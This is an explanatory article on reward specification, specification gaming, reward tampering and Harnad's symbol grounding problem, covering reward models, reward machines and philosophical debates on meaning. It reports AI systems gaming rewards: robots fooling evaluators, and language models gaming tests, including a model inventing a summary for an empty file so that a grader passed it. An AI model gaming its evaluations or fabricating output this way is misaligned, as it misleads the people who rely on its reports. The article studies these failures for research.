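# Reward specification and the symbol grounding problem

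## Rewards, reward models and the question of what they refer to

In machine learning, reward specification is the task of stating what a learning system should achieve, in a form that a computer can evaluate. The designer usually does this with a number that goes up when things go well. Getting the number right is hard, and a system that trains on a slightly wrong one may do something its designer never wanted. The symbol grounding problem, from cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, is Stevan Harnad's question of how the symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read them. The two topics are connected because a reward should be about something, such as a clean table or a true answer, and it is not obvious what makes it about that thing.

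### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*, and its surroundings move to a new state. A reward function *R(s, a)* assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than early ones.

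Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the loop with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, so the policy comes to heat the room when it is cold. Each update uses only a state, an action and a number, and the goal of keeping the people in the room comfortable does not appear in the calculation.

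### Where the number comes from

In many textbook problems the reward is part of the environment, like the score in a video game. In other problems somebody has to supply it, most directly by writing a rule by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes one such rule, a few lines of code meant to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The code multiplies a quantity named "backroll" by a factor that depends on the robot's height, its joint movements and a "backslide" term. It contains no term for a backflip itself. Its writers spent two hours on it, and the robot did learn to flip, though less elegantly than one that learned from human judgements.

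The reward can also come from a sensor or from a program that checks the result. A test suite can check code, and a simulator can check whether a simulated object has reached its place. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, describes the simplest version for robots, the goal predicate, which is a true-or-false test on the final state. Somebody has to write this test too, so it differs from a hand-written rule only in emphasis: the rule defines what should count, and the sensor or program establishes whether it has happened. A simulator can establish this perfectly because its physics engine stores every object's exact position. A real robot can only estimate positions from what it perceives, so Wan and colleagues treat the goal predicate as a method for simulation only. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*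 (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point more generally, noting that the reward for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg "will need to be a function of the robot's sensors".

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that most people can recognise when done but nobody can write a good rule for. People could in principle supply the reward themselves, but training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch. Instead, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to train an agent to do a backflip. A network that is trained on human comparisons and then supplies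 the reward is called a reward model.

Developers of language models took up the method, and there the thing to score is a response *y* to a prompt *x*. Lambert describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state into a single number, *r(x, y)*. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the probability of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

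$$P(y_{\text{preferred}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs that people have judged. If the two scores are equal, the loss on that pair is about 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, it falls to about 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, it climbs to about 2.13. In words, the loss trains the model to give the response that people chose a higher score than the one they turned down, and it punishes confident mistakes most.

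Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, as Lambert points out, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The only evidence the loss uses is which response people picked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the objective "only asks the reward model to rank pairs correctly", but "correctly" here means in agreement with the labels, and a labeller may favour a confident response even when it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that one choice in ten is random. This accounts for occasional slips but not for a bias that most labellers share, because a network that has learned the shared bias predicts the labels better than one that has not.

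### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour "that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of their cases is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. According to a reply in the comments under *Specification gaming*, the arm earned a fixed bonus, intended for grasping the brick, once that face was more than three centimetres up. The arm flipped the red brick over, which raised the bottom face high enough to earn the bonus without involving the blue brick. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller rule would also require the red brick's top to be above its bottom and its bottom to line up with the top of the blue brick. A person who pictures a stack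 of bricks takes such conditions for granted, so they are easy to leave out.

The problem persists in better systems. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define gaming as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend. They built eight test settings for language models, from customer service to programming, and every frontier model they tried gamed at least sometimes in most of them. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the later model in each pair gamed 32% to 170% more often.

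### The robot and the cup

Much of this discussion uses the example of a robot arm beside a table with a cup on it and a shelf within reach. A detector program processes camera images of the scene. It outputs the token CUP_ON_SHELF when it classifies the cup as being on the shelf, and the robot receives a reward whenever the token appears. The designer wants the cup on the shelf, so that is the task concept. The term covers whatever the designer wants the reward to track, whether a physical arrangement like this one or a quality like the truth of an answer.

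If a programmer replaced the token CUP_ON_SHELF throughout the code with a random string of letters, the detector would fire on the same images, the robot would receive the same rewards and training would produce the same policy. So the token's spelling can't be what makes it about cups and shelves, at least as far as the robot is concerned, though the English words help the people who maintain the code. Better candidates are the designer's intention, the fact that cups on shelves normally cause the detector to fire, and the history by which the detector came to work as it does. These can imply different things about what the token refers to. Suppose the detector fires at a photograph of a cup on a shelf. This is a mistake if the designer's intention settles what the token is about. It is less clear that anything has gone wrong if all that matters is what makes the detector fire, since the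 token may have been about cup-like images all along.

The same question arises for a reward model's score, but there are fewer clues to its answer because the score is only a number, with no English name and an arbitrary absolute size. People may call it a helpfulness or truthfulness score, but they have trained the model to predict which response other people will pick. Showing that the score is *about* helpfulness or truth requires an argument.

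### Three places where the connection can fail

The designer's idea affects the robot's eventual behaviour through the written specification, the evaluator that computes the reward, and the goal that the trained agent ends up with. Each can independently fail to refer to the cup.

The **specification** can be at fault even if the detector never makes a mistake. The cup may really be on the shelf every time the reward arrives, but the robot might have swept everything else off to make room, or put the cup there upside down with the tea running out. Wan and colleagues observe that a goal predicate depends only on the final state, so a run can satisfy it exactly and still fail the task. The Lego case is an example, because the brick's underside really was above the threshold. Another is one of the settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, in which a language model had to summarise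 articles and one of the files was empty. The grading program checked only that an answer was present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary for the empty file, and the program, working as designed, passed it.

With the **evaluator**, by contrast, the designer has asked for the right thing, but the device that checks for it gets the facts wrong. *RoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, reports a case very close to the cup. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about physical scenes, rated robot videos on a five-point scale and gave five to one that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it. Human evaluators make such mistakes too. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluator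 to be grasping it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

Even an isolated error in a reward model matters, because training reinforces the behavior that the error rewards. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CriticHack*, using a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model named Robometer scored each attempt from a few video frames and the instruction. Training against it raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the same policy was trained on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer share barely changed. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from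 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

The comparison shows that the fault lay with Robometer, because the trouble nearly vanished when a correct evaluator replaced it and the task, layout and training method stayed the same. Luo and colleagues trace the problem to the kinds of failure that the robot produces. Most failed attempts hardly move anything and score low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher, so training shifts the policy towards it as well as towards success. The usual check on a reward model would not have caught this, because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure a respectable 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, hardly better than chance.

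A robot can also corrupt the evaluator more directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a reward function that rewards the wrong behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, the agent might alter the images that reach the reward model, or the code that computes the reward. Reward gaming in this sense covers both the flipped brick and the wrong drawer, but separating the two cases helps with the question of reference. The rule for the brick described the wrong state of affairs, whereas the instruction for the drawer named the right one but the score did not match the instruction.

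Learned reward models blur the boundary between specification and evaluator. The only written rule may be a sentence or two of instructions to the labellers, and the network's weights serve as both rule and detector. If labellers were asked to choose the true answer but chose the confident one, the fault seems to lie in the evaluator, because the request was right. If nobody told them to care about truth, the fault more likely lies in the specification.

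**The goal of the trained agent** can still be wrong when the designer has described the task properly and the detector is accurate throughout training, because the reward shapes the policy without writing a goal into it. If every cup in training happened to be red, a policy that puts red things on the shelf earns as much as one that puts cups there, and the difference shows only when a blue cup or a red apple turns up. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The essay *Reward Function Design* compares it to the way many people avoid an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, although the brain's own reward system would rate taking it as good. Leike and colleagues use the broader term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the reward function that an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. This gap includes plain incompetence,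 as when training stalls early or the agent explores too little, so a robot that drops the cup need not have the wrong goal. The red-cup policy is harder to spot because it can collect every available reward until training ends.

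## Harnad's symbol grounding problem and the senses of "grounding"

The spelling of CUP_ON_SHELF makes no difference to the robot, and Harnad raised a similar point about computer models of the mind. Many cognitive scientists in the 1980s held that the mind is a symbol system and that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rule. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked where the symbols in such a system could get their meaning.

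### Symbols and borrowed meaning

Harnad draws a definition from the literature on computation. A symbol system has:

1. arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer;
2. explicit rules for manipulating the tokens;
3. rules that themselves consist of tokens;
4. manipulation that depends only on the tokens' shapes, never on their meanings;
5. manipulation that works by combining and recombining tokens;
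6. primitive tokens;
7. composite strings of tokens;
8. a systematic interpretation, so that people can assign meanings to the whole system and all its parts.

Column addition is a simple example. A clerk who has never learned what numerals are for could add two long numbers correctly every time by following a written table (where a 7 stands above a 5, write 2 and carry 1). A thermostat does not qualify because, although it behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no explicit statement of that rule.

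The clerk's numerals have derived meaning, which something has because somebody reads it that way. A state would have intrinsic meaning if it meant something whether or not anyone interpreted it, as most people assume their own thoughts do. Harnad calls the meaning of a computer's symbols "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads, and compares it to the meaning of the words in a book.

The argument draws on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which Searle, who knows no Chinese, answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he would not understand them. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules would not understand them either.

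Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. In the first version, somebody has to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad considers this difficult but possible, because cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages. They already knew a language and a good deal about the world, including what an ancient people was likely to write about. In the second version, the learner has to acquire a first language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. A purely symbolic model of the mind is in much the same position as this second learner.

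Defenders of the symbolic approach, such as Jerry Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad answers that making this connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition. In the example of the robot and the cup, the hard part is building a detector that can reliably pick out cups on shelves. Attaching a token to the detector's output is then trivial.

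In another footnote, Harnad describes a practical symptom of ungrounded symbols. A program may answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then give an answer that fails to account for a telephone still existing after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. The programmer has to anticipate every such contingency, and Harnad suspects that there is no end to them because the program's knowledge is ungrounded, though he does not test this diagnosis. The contingencies resemble the missing conditions in the Lego rule. Harnad also limits the problem to models of cognition, since an engineer has no reason to demand intrinsic meaning if ungrounded symbols can do everything the engineer wants. He adds that grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

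### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's proposed solution starts from two human abilities, discrimination and identification. People discriminate when they tell one horse from another, for example, and judge how alike the two are. They identify when they call a horse a horse and not a mule. The horse itself is the distal object, and the pattern of light it casts on the retina is its proximal projection.

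An **iconic representation** is an internal analogue copy of an object's projection on the sensory surfaces. A system can discriminate between two inputs using only their icons, by superimposing them and registering how far they differ. Icons are not enough to identify an object as a horse, because horses project countless different shapes, which blend into those of mules and donkeys.

A **categorical representation** therefore keeps only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from whatever a viewer might confuse with them. Some feature detectors may be innate, but Harnad expects people to learn most of them, and suggests that neural networks could do this learning. A network receives icons and feedback about their correct names, and adjusts its weights until it names them correctly. Harnad says that this resolves the confusion only "provisionally", for the alternatives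 the network has been trained on. A network that only has to distinguish horses from stones can use much cruder features than one that must also reject donkeys. Robometer's trouble with the wrong drawer was a similar weakness.

Neither kind of representation means anything yet, according to Harnad. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and the name "horse" is so far just a response that horses reliably trigger. Meaning requires a third step, in which the system combines names into **symbolic representations** that describe what belongs to what. Suppose that a system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" separately. It can then form

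$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} \;\&\; \text{stripes}$$

and "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two names. Somebody who had never seen a zebra could recognise one on first meeting it. Harnad thinks that the rest of a language could be built up from grounded names in the same way.

Harnad proposes two tests for whether symbols' meanings are intrinsic to a system. The system must satisfy the eight-part definition, and it must be able to tell apart, name and describe everything its symbols are about. The second test is demanding. A system with the full range of human linguistic and sensorimotor abilities would pass what Harnad calls the Total Turing Test, but a cup detector falls far short of that. Harnad accepts that even passing this test would not guarantee subjective meaning, but considers it as close as anyone can hope to get.

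### How few words need direct grounding

If a definition can pass grounding from "horse" and "stripes" to "zebra", most words may not need direct contact with the world. Harnad and several colleagues tried to work out how many words do need it. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) treats four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. It calls a set of words a grounding set if a reader who knows those words could learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order.

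If a dictionary defines "good" using "bad" and "bad" using "good", a reader who knows neither word has to learn one of them in some other way. The same is true of longer loops, so a grounding set must contain at least one word from every loop in the dictionary, and any set that does is sufficient. Once the known words break every loop, there is always some unknown word whose definition uses only known ones. Learning that word makes other definitions readable, and the reader can continue until no unknown words remain.

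Graph theorists call a set that breaks every loop a feedback vertex set. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. One simplification is to delete every word that does not help to define another, and to repeat this until no more deletions are possible. What remains is called the kernel, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) shows that every smallest grounding set lies inside it. For the four dictionaries, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues obtained these figures:

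| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words in the kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Between 1.3% and 1.5% of the words are therefore enough to define the rest. Cambridge and Longman are dictionaries for learners, and their editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 familiar words. The smallest sets are less than a quarter of that size. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum, because the search had not quite finished after several days.

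The exact numbers depend on some large simplifications. The analysis ignores grammar and word order, and it uses only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) explains the second simplification: when a definition contains a word with several meanings, an algorithm cannot easily tell which one the editor intended. Earlier researchers assumed that it was the first.

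A small grounding set may also include words for things that one cannot point at. Each dictionary has a vast number of smallest sets, and in every one that the researchers examined, at least half the words come from the core, a densely interlinked part of the kernel. People tend to learn core words early and use them often, but these words are less concrete than those in the rest of the kernel. The core words in a smallest set are less concrete still. A child would presumably ground a larger and more concrete vocabulary first, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues claim only that a smallest set would suffice in principle. They also assume that some words are already grounded, so their calculation cannot explain how a system grounds even one.

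### What would count as a solution

Critics doubted that Harnad's neural network could do this either. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) argue that a solution must meet a "zero semantical commitment condition", which prevents it from assuming the meanings it is supposed to explain. The designer may not build meanings into the system in advance, and nobody may supply them from outside. The system may have its own sensors, algorithms and other resources, as long as none of them already carries meaning.

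Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to Harnad's proposal by imagining PERC, an artificial agent with a video camera and neural networks. PERC is meant to form a category such as "quadruped animal" from its camera images. If somebody trains its networks on selected examples and corrects their output, the category comes from the trainer. Unsupervised networks find structure without labeled answers, but Taddeo and Floridi argue that they still need built-in biases and someone to check whether the resulting groups make sense. They reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that none meets the condition, though they allow that the systems might work well as engineering.

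The roboticist Luc Steels shares part of this concern but reaches the opposite conclusion in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). He calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method, such as a classifier working on sensor data, for deciding which objects it applies to. By this standard Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, already used grounded symbols. It could follow instructions to go into the next room and approach a big pyramid. But its designers had defined "big" and "pyramid" by hand, so the meanings came from them. Steels raises the same objection to robots that learn from labelled examples, since people choose the examples and supply the words.

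Steels asks for a robot that establishes its own links between objects, concepts and words. The evidence that this is possible comes from experiments in which artificial agents play language games, such as a guessing game about colours. To refer to an object, a speaker finds a concept that fits it and says the associated word, and the listener uses its own concepts to work out which object the speaker means. When communication fails, the agents can adjust their words and concepts. Steels takes the agents' growing success at these games as the objective test of whether the problem has been solved.

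Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, asks in reply for whom this counts as success. The programmers set the agents' goals and chose settings that let the agents reach them, so on this view the standard still comes from outside the agents. Müller grants that the experiments partly model how communication works, but points out that a model need not produce what the real process does, just as a model of lactation doesn't produce milk.

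Müller, however, argues that no system could meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition. Using a symbol meaningfully requires a difference between using it rightly and wrongly, which requires goals. A system without goals cannot succeed or fail at anything, but if it has goals, either they were built in or somebody supplied them, and the condition seems to forbid both. Müller makes this objection to Taddeo and Floridi's later proposal, in which a robot's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that accompany its actions. If the robot has no goals, Müller sees nothing that would make those states symbols.

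This is a strong objection to the condition, because even a child might fail it. Children are born with perceptual biases and are then corrected by adults who already speak the language. The objection also weakens Müller's reply to Steels, because if every system with goals got them from somewhere, a standard that comes from outside can't be a special defect of robots. Steels's agents show that machines can develop shared words for a small domain without a person supplying each label. To pass Harnad's behavioural test, however, a system would have to recognise and describe everything one can talk about, which is much harder than passing a colour game. Müller suggests working on an "easy" problem, how to explain and reproduce the abilities that go with meaning, and separating it from the "hard" problem of how physics gives rise to meaning at all.

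### Five senses of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

*Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city. *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to representations of perception and movement, so that "football" is tied to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of kicking. *Relational grounding* connects words to other words, as when "bachelor" gets some of its meaning from "unmarried" and "male". *Communicative grounding* is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other, for instance when one asks the other to rephrase an ambiguous remark. *Epistemic grounding* ties language to a store of information, as in MYCIN, a medical program from the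 1970s that compared a patient's symptoms with its database of facts and rules about blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Tying a word to other words repeats the dictionary problem, and tying it to a database only connects it to more symbols. Two speakers can negotiate what they both mean by a word, but this doesn't explain how either speaker's words came to be about anything. Sensorimotor grounding, the solution they attribute to Harnad, looks more promising, but they object that it connects a word to a sensory representation without explaining how that representation connects to the world. If the representation does so by resembling its object, then the resemblance, rather than the word's link to a sensory representation, explains the connection to the world.

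To separate sensorimotor grounding from reference, they imagine a model trained to predict recordings of people's sensory and motor signals. Its words would have rich connections to sights, sounds and movements, but it would never have interacted with the things recorded. They conclude that even the fullest sensorimotor grounding does not guarantee reference.

The distinction is useful in the cup example. A programmer could link CUP_ON_SHELF to camera images, to rules that also contain CUP and SHELF, and to a database entry about crockery, and the engineers could agree on what counts as "on". None of this would settle whether the token is about cups on shelves or about images that look like them.

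The argument is less fair as a reading of Harnad's 1990 paper. Harnad did include a causal link to the world, running from the object through its projection on the senses to the changes that learning produces in the system. Harnad also denied that icons and categories have meaning on their own, and relied on the system's ability to identify and describe real objects. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog post replying to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad agrees that the problem is about referents, and defines direct grounding as the capacity to recognise and manipulate them. Harnad also remarks in the post that "intrinsic meaning" is a phrase whose meaning Harnad doesn't really know, although the 1990 paper had posed the problem as making a symbol's interpretation "intrinsic to the system".

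They also disagree about neural networks. In 1990 Harnad held that networks are not symbol systems, because their internal patterns do not recombine like the parts of a sentence, so the symbol grounding problem does not apply to them. Taken literally, this would exempt a reward model. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that networks compute with vectors (lists of numbers), and that the question of what makes a symbol about anything applies equally to vectors. By 2023 Harnad was also treating vectors as symbols, arguing that computation on them depends only on arbitrary shapes.

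The remaining dispute is about what establishes reference. Harnad requires that the system can recognise and handle the referents of at least a minimal set of words, which excludes a model that has only ever processed text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of the opposing argument, requires that a state carries information about something in the world and was selected for carrying it. The information can reach the system through other people's words, so the system doesn't need a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a state could refer in this way without the system having a mind or understanding anything.

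## Whether a specified reward inherits the problem

Harnad limited the symbol grounding problem to models of the mind, whereas a reward function is a piece of engineering. Showing that the flipped Lego brick is related to the Chinese dictionary therefore requires an argument. The argument below is a reconstruction from premises by several authors, none of whom presents it in this form.

1. A designer states a goal in task concepts, such as the cup being on the shelf.
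2. A program computes the reward from tokens or signals, and their link to the task concepts is no part of the computation.
3. People supply the link by interpreting the tokens.
4. Optimisation finds cases where the computation and the interpretation part.

If all four are true, training can raise the reward without achieving the goal, because the reward's meaning depends on somebody outside the system, as Harnad argued about symbols in general.

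The first premise follows *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which separates the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it. The second and third come from Harnad's account of symbol systems, in which rules operate on shapes and readers provide the meanings. The fourth generalises from the cases of specification gaming that Krakovna and colleagues describe.

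### Defining a task and expressing it

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. They separate the question of what task Alice wants done from the question of which learning signal will get Bob to do it, and they treat reward as an answer only to the second. Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive or represent. If she thinks of it in ordinary language, they expect it to be hard to convey through reward because of an "apparent mismatch in abstraction". This supports the first premise, except where the designer wants nothing beyond what the reward measures, as when a researcher only wants to know how high a game score an algorithm can reach.

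Their main result concerns a different obstacle. They let Alice define a task precisely, for example as a list of acceptable policies, and consider rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward. One small example has two states with two actions in each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes the first action in at least one state, so three of the four possible policies qualify. Suppose a reward makes all three optimal. Switching to the second action in either state then loses no reward, so switching in both loses none either, and the unacceptable policy is also optimal. A looser standard requires only that the acceptable policies beat the unacceptable one, and it can be met here by giving less reward for the second action in both states.

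This failure doesn't involve symbol grounding, because the reward function takes the exact state as input and Alice's task contains no words. So even if the argument succeeds, it can't explain every gap between a task and a reward.

### Reward machines and labelling functions

The second premise is easiest to examine in a reward machine, a way of writing rewards that makes the link to the world a separate component. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent's position alone cannot determine the reward, because an agent in the office may or may not have fetched the coffee. A reward machine solves this by tracking progress with a small number of internal states, such as "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "finished", and it moves between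 them when certain propositions become true.

In the notation of Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, the machine's state *u* and the reward *r* are

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t,\, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_t = \delta_r\big(u_t,\, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

The labelling function *L* takes what has just happened in the environment and returns the set of propositions that are true. The rules δ_u and δ_r, which update the machine's state and assign the reward, receive only this set.

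A machine for the cup task might use two propositions, HOLDING_CUP and CUP_ON_SHELF, and give a reward of 1 when the second follows the first. If a programmer changed *L* so that both propositions tracked a spoon, the unchanged machine would reward the robot for shelving spoons.

Li and colleagues call the task of connecting such propositions, for example "the robot is holding the cup", to the world the symbol grounding problem. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) calls *L* the "symbol grounding function". This is close to Steels's sense of grounding, but Harnad requires much more.

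*L* is also a program, so the computation does include a link from signals to tokens. But no step in it compares that link with what the designer means by a cup on a shelf. Even in a simulator that stores exact positions, somebody had to decide which coordinates count as "on". The second premise is true if it means that this comparison happens outside the computation.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object to labelling functions because a user has to build one for every environment and task. They replace the propositions with formulas that the machine applies directly to the agent's observations, and obtain the same results as existing reward machine methods. The formulas still need interpretation, because a condition such as *x* > 4 expresses the designer's goal only if *x* really is the height of the cup.

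### Noisy labels

Most research on reward machines assumes a perfect labelling function. Li and colleagues studied agents that have only an approximate one. The rewards in their experiments still followed the true labels, so labelling errors affected only the agent's estimate of its progress through the task.

In one experiment a household robot had to make sure that the kitchen chores were done. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot couldn't see which until it entered the kitchen. A standard method treats the labels at each step as independent, so after *t* steps outside the kitchen it estimates the probability that a given chore has been done at some point as

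$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^t$$

After ten steps the estimate is 98%, although the robot has learned nothing and the true probability is still one in three. Agents that used this method failed to learn the task. In a mining task, agents with the same method usually dug repeatedly in one square because each dig raised their estimate of having found gold, even though a square either contained gold or didn't.

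Another method treats whatever is most likely as certain. It failed in a driving task in which the agent could not see the traffic light while reversing. Because the light was usually green, the method would count a car reversing through the junction as not having run a red light, so the agent had an incentive to reverse through without waiting. Li and colleagues did much better by training a network to predict the machine's state from the whole history, but that network needs correct labels during training. A follow-up, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), extends this work and notes that earlier frameworks did not account for either ambiguity in the vocabulary or noise.

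Parac and colleagues took on a harder version, in which the agent has to learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. They illustrate the noise with a grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines, and a coffee sensor that is 99% accurate whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor fires, the probability that there really is a coffee machine is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

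Because coffee machines are so rare, about a third of the detector's alarms are false. A detector's accuracy is therefore of little use in judging how far to trust its output unless one also knows how common the object is.

In the experiments, a detection was correct with probability 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. A learner that assumed perfect labels solved the office tasks without noise but did much worse with it. The new method, which keeps a probability for each state of the machine, solved the coffee task at all three levels. With detections at 0.8, it handled sequences of up to three locations, but its performance began to drop at four and was far worse at five.

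When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy, the learned machine outperformed a correct one they had written by hand. False alarms kept moving the handwritten machine towards "finished", which could end an episode early, while the learned machine moved towards it more slowly. So a machine that represents the task correctly may not be the best one to train on if its labels are unreliable.

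In these experiments, the learner knew for certain whether each episode had ended in success. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable where a supervisor, such as a human, can accurately judge whether an episode succeeded. The supervisor's judgement connects the symbols to the designer's goal, as we would expect from the third premise.

### Learning the labels from reward

If rewards carry information about the task, an agent might work out from them what the symbols stand for. Umili and colleagues tried this with an agent that has the reward machine but no labelling function. The agent sees images and receives rewards, and a neural network learns whichever labels make the machine's output match the rewards.

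Several labellings may fit the data equally well. In one example from Umili and colleagues, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, a patch of lava and a door, in any order. If the reward depends only on how many of the three it has visited, a network that swaps the labels for the pickaxe and the door still predicts every reward correctly, and more experience will never expose the mistake. Umili and colleagues call an unintended labelling that fits the data a reasoning shortcut, and they provide an algorithm that finds the shortcuts that would still fit a complete set of observations.

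The swap is harmless for this task, but it would matter if somebody reused the labels to send the agent to get a pickaxe. Training on several tasks could help, since a task that requires only the pickaxe would reveal this swap. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) applies the technique to agents that must follow many different instructions, and so drops the usual assumption that the labelling function is known.

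Reward can also pull a symbol away from its ordinary meaning. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for Atari games whose policies include logical rules such as "go right if you are left of a ladder". In *Kangaroo*, "left of" should apply only if the player and the ladder are on the same platform, whereas in *Seaquest* it should apply to a diver at any depth. The paper reports that concepts learned from reward alone are often poor or uninterpretable. *GRAIL* therefore uses a language model to supply a generic version of "left of", and penalises the agent for departing from it. If the penalty is too strong, the agent can't adapt the concept to the game, and if it is too weak, the concept may lose its meaning.

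Both papers show that a symbol can help an agent earn reward without meaning what its name suggests. They also show that the ordinary meaning isn't always the right target. For example, a designer who writes "left of the ladder" in *Kangaroo* presumably wants the version that takes platforms into account.

### Proofs and programs

The second premise fails for goals that are about symbols. A proof checker accepts a formal proof if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the designer's goal is a valid derivation of a particular formula, the checker tests for exactly that, and nobody has to interpret the formula. Checkmate is similar, because the rules of chess define it entirely by the position on the board.

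Interpretation matters again once the designer cares what the formula means. Somebody has to translate a theorem into formal language, and the translation can be wrong. For example, if the translated assumptions accidentally contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will correctly accept a useless proof.

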